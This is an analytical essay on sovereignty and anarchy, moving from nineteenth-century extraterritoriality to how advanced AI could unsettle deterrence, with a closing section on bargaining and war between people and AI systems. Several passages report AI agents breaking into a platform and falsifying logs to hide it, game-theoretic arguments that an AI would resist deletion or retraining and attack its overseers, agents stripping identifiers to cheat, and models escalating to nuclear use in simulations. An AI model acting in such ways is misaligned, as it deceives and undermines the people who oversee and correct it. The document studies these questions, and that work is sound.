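China lost its legal equality after Britain defeated it in 1842. Britain made it open five ports, give up Hong Kong and pay 21 million dollars. In 1843 China agreed that British consuls would try British subjects accused of crimes on Chinese soil. Other powers soon obtained similar rights. According to *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia*, the powers imposed these foreign courts because they considered countries such as China insufficiently civilised.

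This privilege, called extraterritoriality, somewhat resembled diplomatic immunity but covered ordinary merchants and sailors and was not reciprocal. A British trader who stabbed someone in Shanghai went before a British consul, while a Chinese sailor who did the same in London went before an English judge. Because China had no court of its own in London, it could not respond in kind if British consuls behaved badly in Shanghai.

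Japan accepted similar treaties in 1858, after American warships had forced it to open its ports. Britain agreed on 16 July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, and the change took effect in 1899. Britain and the United States did not give up their courts in China until 1943.

The timing of Britain's treaty with Japan complicates the obvious explanation, which is Japan's military strength. Britain signed nine days before Japan and China started fighting, so it can't have been rewarding Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Many foreign observers expected China to win, partly because its fleet had two German-built battleships that were larger than any Japanese ship.

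Japan had also spent years working to meet the legal requirements. It adopted a criminal code modelled on France's and a constitution, and it agreed that British courts would stay until its remaining new codes were in force. Siam, now Thailand, never defeated a great power, but it rewrote its laws and had got rid of foreign courts by the end of the 1930s, which suggests that legal reform could work without much military strength.

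Japan's military strength still mattered. Britain wanted a capable partner against Russia, and Germany and France signed their own new treaties with Japan only in 1896, after its victory over China. China regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1943 more because Britain and the United States wanted it to keep fighting Japan as their ally than because it had reformed its laws. Military strength probably explains why the great powers took Japan seriously, while its new legal codes gave them a respectable reason to agree to new treaties and removed their main excuse for refusing.

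Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"* (2014), adds that the standard was so vague that it served as cover for power politics. Japan used the standard's vague language to argue for full membership, while China was slower to see how much the language mattered. That may be true of China in general, but its officials could use international law when they had the chance. In 1864 a Prussian warship captured three Danish merchant ships in Chinese waters. Chinese officials protested, drawing on a new translation of an American textbook on international law, and the Prussians released the ships and paid compensation.

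Japan also learned to exclude others, imposing its own consular courts on Korea in 1876 and on China after the war of 1894–95. Shogo Suzuki, in *Civilization and Empire* (2009), calls the society that China and Japan encountered "Janus-faced" because its members cooperated with one another while forcing "civilisation" on everyone else. In 1905 Japan took control of Korea's foreign relations. Two years later the Korean emperor sent three envoys to another peace conference in The Hague to protest, but the conference refused to seat them. Japan annexed Korea in 1910.

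### Two orders or one?

Edward Keene argues in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002) that Bull and most other theorists have told only "half of the story". In his account, Europeans built two kinds of order from the seventeenth century on. Among themselves they came to practise toleration, with each state recognising the others' independence and letting them live as they liked. Outside Europe they built empires whose declared purpose was to spread civilisation.

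The two orders treated sovereignty differently. As Keene puts it, a British diplomat would have found it inconceivable to claim any of France's sovereign powers, but a British official in India would readily take over some of a prince's powers, even if a treaty guaranteed them. In 1856, for example, the East India Company annexed the kingdom of Awadh despite having treaties with it, saying that its ruler governed badly. The British lawyer Henry Maine, who advised on the Indian princes, wrote that sovereignty had always been "regarded as divisible".

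Keene traces this idea to Hugo Grotius, whom Bull had admired as an early theorist of a society of states. Grotius thought that one state could acquire some of another's sovereign powers, and that private persons could claim unoccupied land and fight for it if no government protected their rights. Keene adds that Grotius mostly meant these rules for everyone, but that later Europeans applied them selectively. Perry Anderson is harsher in *The Standard of Civilization*. He points out that Grotius let kings punish serious violations of natural law anywhere, even those that did not concern them. Anderson regards this as a licence for conquest.

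If Keene is right, the English School's evidence covers less of the world than it seems. By 1914 Europeans ruled all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia. People in a colony lived under a ruler with police and an army, not under anarchy, so their experience can't show that anarchy is bearable. Bull's account may still explain how Britain and France kept order between themselves, but not what either did in West Africa.

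Keene's division is a little too neat. Austria showed little toleration when it intervened in Naples in 1821, and China and the Ottoman Empire fell somewhere between his two orders. He thinks the orders later mixed. Europeans fought the First World War against one another in the name of civilisation, and after 1945 they gradually accepted that every nation had a right to govern itself. In his view the United Nations has inherited both purposes, because it protects states' independence and promotes human rights and progress within them. He does not claim to know how to reconcile the two.

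### The English School's replies

Bull and his colleague Adam Watson had answered a similar complaint in *The Expansion of International Society* (1984), a collection they edited, by saying that the historical record was Eurocentric, not their own perspective. Little thinks their account was better than its reputation. Bull called it absurd to suppose that ancient states such as China and Persia became sovereign only when they joined a European club. He and Watson also reported that many new states saw their independence as a "re-admission" to a wider society from which Europeans had wrongly excluded them.

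But the book tended to describe the newcomers as joining something that others had made. *The study of international society after Watson* objects that they arrived with memories of other systems they had belonged to. China, for instance, had long received tribute missions from Korea and other neighbours, so its officials already knew about relations between states.

In *The Globalization of International Society*, Dunne and Reus-Smit (2017) revised the account of how international society expanded, with a large group of contributors that included Neta Crawford, who wrote from an indigenous perspective. They preferred "globalization" to "expansion" because influence ran in both directions. They also acknowledged the violence of imperialism, treated cultures as internally diverse, and dropped Bull's distinction between an international system and an international society.

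Bull could use that distinction to say that Pizarro and Atahualpa had contact without sharing a society, and someone who gives it up needs another way to describe Cajamarca. The historian Tomoko Akami, who reviewed the book in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reading Room*, pointed out that a worldwide society of sovereign states has existed for only about half a century, and suggested that cooperation among empires might describe the earlier period better. These later authors have accepted most of Keene's facts but disagree with critics like Akami about whether "international society" is the right name for what those facts describe.

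### Weakness and recognition

Who was conquered depended on more than weakness. Belgium was small and its neighbours could easily have overrun it, yet in 1885 the great powers accepted its king, Leopold II, as ruler of a private colony in the Congo more than seventy times Belgium's size. His agents had collected hundreds of treaties in which chiefs gave up their land. European lawyers recognised the chiefs' authority to give up this land but not their right to keep it. When the powers met in Berlin to discuss the region's future, they did not invite the chiefs.

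The table gives examples of peoples and states that were much weaker than the powers that threatened them.

| | Stayed independent | Lost independence |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised** | Denmark, Switzerland | Poland in 1795, Korea in 1910, Ethiopia in 1936 |
| **Unrecognised** | Haiti from 1804 to 1825, the Mapuche until the 1880s | The Cherokee, the kingdoms of the Congo |

Recognition did not guarantee a state's survival, and a state could survive without it. Ethiopia was a member of the League of Nations when Italy conquered it. Haiti drove out a French army and survived for 21 years without French recognition. To get that recognition, it had to promise 150 million francs to a French envoy who arrived with warships.

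Still, a weak state with recognition could get help from stronger ones. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain had a reason to fight and could cite a treaty. No government had promised to defend the Congolese chiefs, and none would have received their ambassador. Recognition could even help a conquered state regain its independence. Genoa was not restored, but Poland, Korea and Ethiopia were, partly because other governments remembered them as states.

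Some of this protection may have come from strength or location. Governments were more willing to recognise peoples who could resist them, and Britain cared about Belgium partly because of its ports. These examples do not show how often each outcome occurred, because hundreds of unrecognised peoples left few diplomatic records. The examples do suggest that weakness was much more dangerous for people whom nobody else had a duty to help or an interest in helping.

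Hume wrote in 1751 that Europeans had been tempted to treat American Indians like his imaginary creatures who are too weak to make their resentment felt, and so to "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The Indians were not such creatures, but Europeans had enough power over them to treat them that way.

Most former colonies are now recognised states, but many indigenous peoples still live inside states they never agreed to join. Humphreys observes that their struggle for rights crosses borders but has not yet won a consensus. In 2007 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration on those rights by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later changed their position. The declaration is not binding, and under its last article it does not authorise anyone to break up an existing state.

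## Does advanced AI remove what made anarchy among states bearable?

States have managed without a common ruler partly because they are hard to destroy, can retaliate after an attack and usually gain or lose power slowly. They can also see many breaches of their agreements, and only a few states matter in most bargains. Hobbes added that sovereigns protect their subjects' industry. Advanced AI could weaken all these conditions, but most of the danger would come from systems nobody has built yet.

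### Destruction and retaliation

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what other governments might fear if the United States had far more capable AI than anyone else. The United States might use it to design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or manipulate foreign politics. The paper calls the worst case "trampling", in which the leading state uses its AI to threaten another country's survival.

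Clausewitz held that war never consists of a single blow, but a cyberattack could come closer to one than an invasion does. Power stations that run the same program share its flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw may be able to shut down many stations at once. States have recovered from such attacks so far. Shortly before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some the Ukrainian army relied on, but the army kept fighting. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws first.

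A nuclear-armed state can also retaliate. AI might weaken this deterrent by helping an attacker find hidden submarines or shoot down missiles, but the attacker would need near-perfect results. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 380 of an enemy's 400 warheads, and missile defences then have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of the other twenty. The chance that at least one gets through is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all twenty, the defences would have to stop each one about 99.5 per cent of the time, and the attacker could not rehearse the attack against the real enemy. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could give any state such an advantage.

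A government may still lose faith in its deterrent before anyone can defeat it. It might then build more warheads or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

### Faster shifts in power

A small lead in AI could grow because AI systems can help develop better ones, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Suppose, for example, that country A's AI stands at 1.2 on some scale and country B's at 1. If both improved by the same percentage each year, A would stay 20 per cent ahead. If instead each country's yearly growth rate were always half its current level, A would start at 60 per cent and B at 50 per cent, and both rates would rise as the systems improved. After a year A would be at 3 and B at 2, and after eighteen months A would be at 12 and B at 4.

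Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments could end this growth early, and B could narrow the gap by copying or stealing A's methods. But even a brief burst could give B a reason to attack A's AI programme while it still can. In Powell's account of war, a state that declines slowly can usually bargain, while one that expects to be much weaker soon may prefer to fight. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree widely about how likely an attack on a rival's AI programme is.

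### What rivals can see, and how many there are

Satellites can photograph a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to check that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no secret ones. The first check is hard partly because anyone with a full copy of an AI model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a government could alter a model soon after it passed an inspection. The second might require tracking large numbers of AI chips across the country.

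There are still few important players. The United States and China have most of the chips and researchers needed for the most advanced AI, and Aarne and Petrie note that no country can make the best chips alone. Suppliers such as the Netherlands, which makes essential machines for chip factories, therefore have some influence too. But as methods improve, a system of a given ability needs fewer chips, so more states may be able to build one.

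### Would rulers still need their subjects?

Hobbes thought subjects could keep working behind the frontier because their sovereign protected them. He explained the sovereign's motive in chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects". A king whose farmers are starving can't pay an army or find healthy men to serve in it, so he has a reason to protect them even if he doesn't care about them.

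Automation could remove that reason. If machines grew the food, ran the factories and fought the wars, a ruler could be rich and secure while his subjects were poor. He might still keep foreign armies out, but his subjects would be doing less work for him to protect. Defeat could also become worse for ordinary people, because a conqueror would no longer need their obedience, which gave Hobbes's victor a motive to spare them.

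Several things would have to be true for this to happen:

- Machines do nearly all the work that the state depends on, including repairing and guarding the machines.
- The ruler can collect the income from this work without the cooperation of many people.
- The ruler can replace soldiers and police officers, who might otherwise refuse to act against their own families.
- Voters, courts and customs are too weak to make the ruler share.

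In some large autocracies, such as China and Russia, elections and courts already cannot force the leadership to share. But no large country can yet run its economy, army and police mostly with machines. In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions still bring in about half of all tax revenue.

Oil states are the nearest comparison, and in 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the AI version of the oil states' problem "the intelligence curse". Equatorial Guinea has exported oil since the 1990s under a president who took power in 1979, and much of its population is still poor. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied many countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil does not generally make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Its example suggests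 that automation would be less dangerous in a country whose people could already remove their rulers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

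1. A state that builds superintelligence first may dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They can begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
4. Each state expects this and does not make a bid for dominance.

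Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already described the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they suggested that governments build data centres away from cities, allow some inspection and explain in advance how they would escalate. The means of sabotage exist, but a settled system of warnings and inspections has only been proposed.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading about timing. A state with submarines at sea can wait until it is sure it is under attack, because it can retaliate afterwards. A government that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's AI project succeeds, so it has a reason to strike even when it is unsure what it has seen.

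In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focused his criticism on detection. Governments can count chips and measure electricity use, but they could miss a better method that needs less of both. They might then spy more aggressively or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect information. AI companies have many employees and imperfect security, so a rival can learn a good deal about their plans. This is plausible for now, but the threat of sabotage gives governments a strong reason to improve the companies' security.

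Even with good information, a government would have to decide when to act, with no event like a nuclear test to mark the arrival of superintelligence. If it attacks too early, it destroys an ordinary business, and if it waits too long, the attack may fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors worried most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. This would make a reasonable red line, but companies can hand research over to AI gradually, so rivals may disagree about when someone has crossed it. Defenders of MAIM correctly answer that vague threats can deter too, but such threats also make it easier for a state to provoke an attack it did not expect.

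Escalation is probably the hardest problem. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND warned in 2025 that attacks on another great power's data centres could lead to a much larger war. States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes, but mostly when the rival had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it.

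Supporters reply that a state could start with secret sabotage, which governments often tolerate, and that an unchecked race may be more dangerous. But such sabotage may only cause a delay. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within about a year.

### A moratorium between two rivals

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two self-interested states would both pause work on superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium usually assume that each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues argue that this no longer holds once governments sufficiently fear losing control of the technology.

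In the model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both states lose *C*.

Suppose the states are equally advanced and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If the outcome of the race is fairly predictable, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time, so it can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so neither state has a reason to break a joint pause if losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

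The model's formulas give the following thresholds for two equally advanced states.

| | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Loser gets nothing, predictable race** | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| **Loser gets nothing, less predictable race** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| **Loser gets 0.3, predictable race** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

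Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. Both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.

A large lead changes the result. Suppose the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway. Its rival races unless *C* is above about 3.9, because racing raises the rival's chance of winning from 5 to about 19 per cent.

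The model makes pausing look easier than a real moratorium would be. When both states pause, one of them still wins, without any risk, as if development were slow and perfectly safe. A ban would keep the prize from both states for as long as it lasted. The states also choose only once, so neither can respond to a breach. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this last limit. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. They cite expert warnings, polls and international summits as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. That may be right, but it doesn't show that either government puts the harm above any of these thresholds.

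### Can a leading state promise restraint?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its rivals if it got far ahead. A promise would be hard to believe because the United States could gain far more by breaking it than it would lose today. A later president might also want different things. Spending money to show good faith would not help much, since an aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

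Costs that a state recovers only by keeping its promise are more useful. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if the United States attacked someone. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They regard both ideas as speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept either today. Congress could more easily demand a say over first strikes. Developers could also instruct AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, although these systems don't always follow instructions.

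Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent war if a rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain one, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then trample the rival. The combined risk is 12 per cent. If the rival would go to war only over a risk above 10 per cent, lowering the 40 per cent to 30 would reduce the combined risk to 9 per cent and prevent war. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, reassurance would have to lower the 40 per cent to 10.

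### Checking the chips

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to make some promises about AI easier to check. Each AI chip would come in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. The second processor could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a monitoring processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

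Inspectors would also examine a sample of new devices. If they checked one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one device from a batch of 1,000 tampered ones, and a chance above 99 per cent for a batch of 5,000.

States might use these devices to limit the computing power used to train an AI model, which would help preserve a balance of power. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a narrower promise not to develop anything that threatens other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals might refuse, because they could fall so far behind that they would have little influence when a new danger appeared. The narrower promise is also harder to verify, since inspectors can't list weapons that nobody has invented.

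Companies already sell secure processors and tamper-resistant hardware, but the full system exists only as a design. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. It would also have gaps. As methods improve, the same limit on computing power would allow more capable AI, and a chip could hardly detect whether the drone it controls is carrying a parcel or a bomb.

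### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than any of these proposals calls for. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official American statement calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls it the "AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round that month, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

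An incident channel would be useful because an AI accident can look like an attack. In July, nearly 700 AI agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. If similar agents got into a Chinese power grid, the American government would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it, as British soldiers did when a Saxon shouted an apology from his trench.

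Before the leaders met again in November, analysts pointed out that neither government had publicly settled what counts as an incident or who would answer a call (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents.

On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should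 involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November.

A promise to involve humans is difficult to check, because a foreign government could rarely tell whether an officer had studied an AI system's advice for an hour or approved it in a second. The incident channel requires less of both sides, but it works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

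## Could people and AI systems keep order without a common power?

Companies own today's AI systems and can switch them off, and governments can give those companies orders, so people and AI systems do not currently live under anarchy. If an AI agent books the wrong flight, the airline deals with the agent's owner. The question is therefore whether both sides could still keep promises and leave each other alone if people could no longer compel some AI systems.

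Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AI systems might keep order without a common power if the law let AI systems own property and make contracts. Their argument is about systems that are roughly as capable as people, can anticipate what people will do, and have goals that partly conflict with ours. It doesn't extend to much weaker systems, which people can control without a bargain, or to much stronger ones, which would have no reason to keep a bargain.

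### Why both sides might attack

A company would rather own an AI system that shares 80 per cent of its goals than one that shares 40 per cent, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the less aligned system. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, even if it is not conscious and hates nobody. Governments would help the owner, so the system also has a reason to disable them. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs to the side choosing.

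| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3,000 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they reflect the assumptions that war destroys much of what the sides are fighting over and that it is better to attack than to be attacked. Threatening to punish the system would not help, because it already expects to be deleted.

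A right not to be deleted could prevent war under some payoffs. In one version of the model, people still make the AI system work for them but treat it better, so it gets 1,500 by obeying and they get 3,500. The system prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. Such a bargain must give the system more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would exist. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because honoring it leaves them with less.

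In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping this promise costs the company little, which makes it easier to believe, but no AI system could enforce it.

### From one large bargain to many small ones

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged them or their property. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computer time, which it could use for its own goals. If one side broke this contract, the courts would still be there to enforce it, whereas a treaty not to attack would be unenforceable because the winner of a war could leave no court to sue in.

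In their model each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. Enough discounting would make even endless trade worth less than attacking, but they ignore discounting because they think it would only increase the number of trades needed. With a discount factor of *d* from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Sides that trade every day meet this condition if they value next year at a little over 80 per cent of this year, but almost nobody would be patient enough to meet it with one trade a year.

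Even plentiful trade leaves people and AI systems in a stag hunt, where refraining from attack is the better choice only if the other side is likely enough to refrain too. If trade gives each side a payoff of 6,000, that likelihood must be more than 50 per cent. At 12,000 the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent, but at 5,001 each side would have to be almost certain that the other would not attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, while AI systems are still weak and the grant is a real concession.

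They support their case with research on people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that trade can change attitudes, but all of these people needed the rest of humanity.

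### Would AI systems still need people?

Trade can continue even if AI systems become better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant 300 dollars to do it, because she can earn 500 dollars from legal work in that time. In the same way, an AI system might hire people to repair its servers if its computing time was worth more on other tasks.

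This depends on what the AI system is short of. People do not need advanced computer chips to live, so a system short of chips can gain by trading food or medicine for them. People do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy might do better to take it and let people starve. American horses faced a similar problem. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

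The figure of 5,000 also depends on treating victory as a one-time gain. An AI system that could run farms and factories by itself would keep earning after it won. If those earnings exceeded the gains from trade, more patience would make attack more attractive, as with a country that can destroy its neighbour. So trade can restrain a system that could replace people but has better uses for its time, though it does little to restrain one that would gain more from the land and power people use than from their work.

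Trade could also increase the danger later, because an AI system might spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to privacy and any right to copy themselves or improve their own abilities. They would also impose duties and base the fine for a breach on how much power it could give the system, even if it had harmed nobody yet.

### Who would enforce the contracts?

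Salib and Goldstein's proposal keeps a common power and puts one of the parties in charge of it, because the judges and police would be human. It resembles the British consular courts in China, which heard Chinese complaints against British traders. For it to work, an AI system would have to expect human judges to rule against other humans.

Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies cannot vote, yet they can enforce contracts and seldom face ruinous taxes, because their host countries profit from the trade. But their article also describes how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, even though this drove away business and made foreigners reluctant to lend.

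They also reassure readers that people could cancel the rights if AI systems did something terrifying. That makes granting the rights less risky for people, but a system clever enough to bargain would presumably also realise that its rights could be cancelled. People would also decide whether to recognise AI systems, as Europeans decided whom to recognise under the standard of civilisation. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that forbid treating AI systems as legal persons.

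If an AI system breaks a contract, a court can take money from its bank account, but it cannot collect from a system that nobody can compel. People could then only refuse to trade with it. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems with companies and nation-states, which can already make contracts and own property. The comparison with companies works while courts can reach a system's property. Once they cannot, the system is more like a state, and its good behaviour would depend on reciprocity.

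### Bargaining with an unfamiliar opponent

Goldstein is less optimistic in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which he wrote alone. He applies Fearon's account of war as a failure of bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that this approach replaced the older picture of states simply seeking victory.

Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of what both sides want. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 per cent from fighting, and avoiding war leaves another 20 per cent to divide between them. But if the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put theirs at 60, the AI side will not accept less than 56 per cent and people will not accept less than 48. No division can satisfy both, because those shares add up to 104 per cent.

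Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is likely. Nobody has fought such a war, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win one. Many people may also find it hard to believe that they could lose to software.

Even if people and AI systems agreed about the odds, people would face the same commitment problem as a declining state, because AI systems can improve suddenly. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, much as a state does when it gives up the high ground on its border.

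Goldstein's most original point is that limits on war may be harder to keep between people and AI systems than between states. States at war often hold back at a river, a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, because each expects the other to notice the same line. An AI system may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside our cities. That makes tit-for-tat difficult, since each side has to know what counts as an equivalent response. Goldstein mentions publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, and even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Both would create something to retaliate against, but they would also require people to give land or secure computers to a possible enemy, which seems a lot to give up for a clearer limit.

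His other proposals include measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. These look more useful, partly because people could adopt them while still in control of the systems.

### How much is an AI system like a state?

AI systems may lack several of the features that allow states to rely on reciprocity.

States tend to last longer than AI systems. Japan is still bound by treaties it signed a century ago. OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, and a single agent may run for only an hour. A system that expects to be deleted next week has little reason to protect next year's trade, unless it cares about a successor that shares its goals.

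**Copying.** Salib and Goldstein suggest that a million copies with the same goals could count as one party if they coordinate. Copies would make that party hard to destroy, so by Spinoza's argument it could safely wait instead of striking first. People could not copy themselves, so waiting would be riskier for them. Copying also weakens punishment, because deleting one copy leaves the others running.

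**Identifiable acts.** An ambassador knows whose police have entered the embassy, but if ten thousand identical agents use the internet, it may be unclear which one broke a promise or whether its owner told it to. Researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers, similar to car number plates, but an agent that wanted to cheat would have reason to remove its own.

States have land, people and trade to lose, while AI systems own nothing. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights would change that, but a fine deters only a system that has a use for money, and we do not know what future systems will want.

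**Reputation.** An AI agent might escape a bad reputation by starting again under another name. But reputation can also be more informative among AI agents than among people, because many agents can be copies of the same model. If one copy cheats, customers have good reason to suspect the rest, whereas one baker's dishonesty gives them little reason to suspect other bakers.

Engineers could supply some of these features by keeping old models, recording what agents do or requiring a deposit before an agent trades. Someone would have to maintain each measure.

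### What language models do in simulated anarchy

Researchers have had language models play many of the games that theorists use to model relations between states, and the models behave very differently from one another. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in 2025 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alongside older strategies such as tit-for-tat. In one tournament, each game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, so players had little to lose later by defecting. Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating, as theorists recommend, while OpenAI's model cooperated nearly all the time.

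AI agents have found it harder to manage shared resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave groups of five agents a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to 100 tonnes, so each agent could take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Piatti's team tested 15 models on this game and two similar ones. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best made it last a full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other.

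Those models are old, but newer ones are not always more cooperative. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points to keep or put into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the players. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, contributed 20 per cent of the time. In a single round, each player ends up with the most points by keeping its own, so reasoning seems to have brought o1 closer to the self-interested player the theory assumes.

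In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tended to escalate, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Payne published a larger test of newer models, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it knew the game had a deadline. Two countries sharing a stock of cod are similarly tempted to overfish when they know which season is the last.

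*Artificial Leviathan* (2024), by Gordon Dai and colleagues, comes closest to Hobbes. Its agents needed food and could farm, trade or rob one another. Conflict was widespread at first, but agents gradually submitted to stronger ones in return for protection, until one ruled them all and life became largely peaceful. The result fits Hobbes's account, but the agents may have been repeating a familiar story. The language model's training text almost certainly included many summaries of *Leviathan*, and the researchers had given the agents a way to submit.

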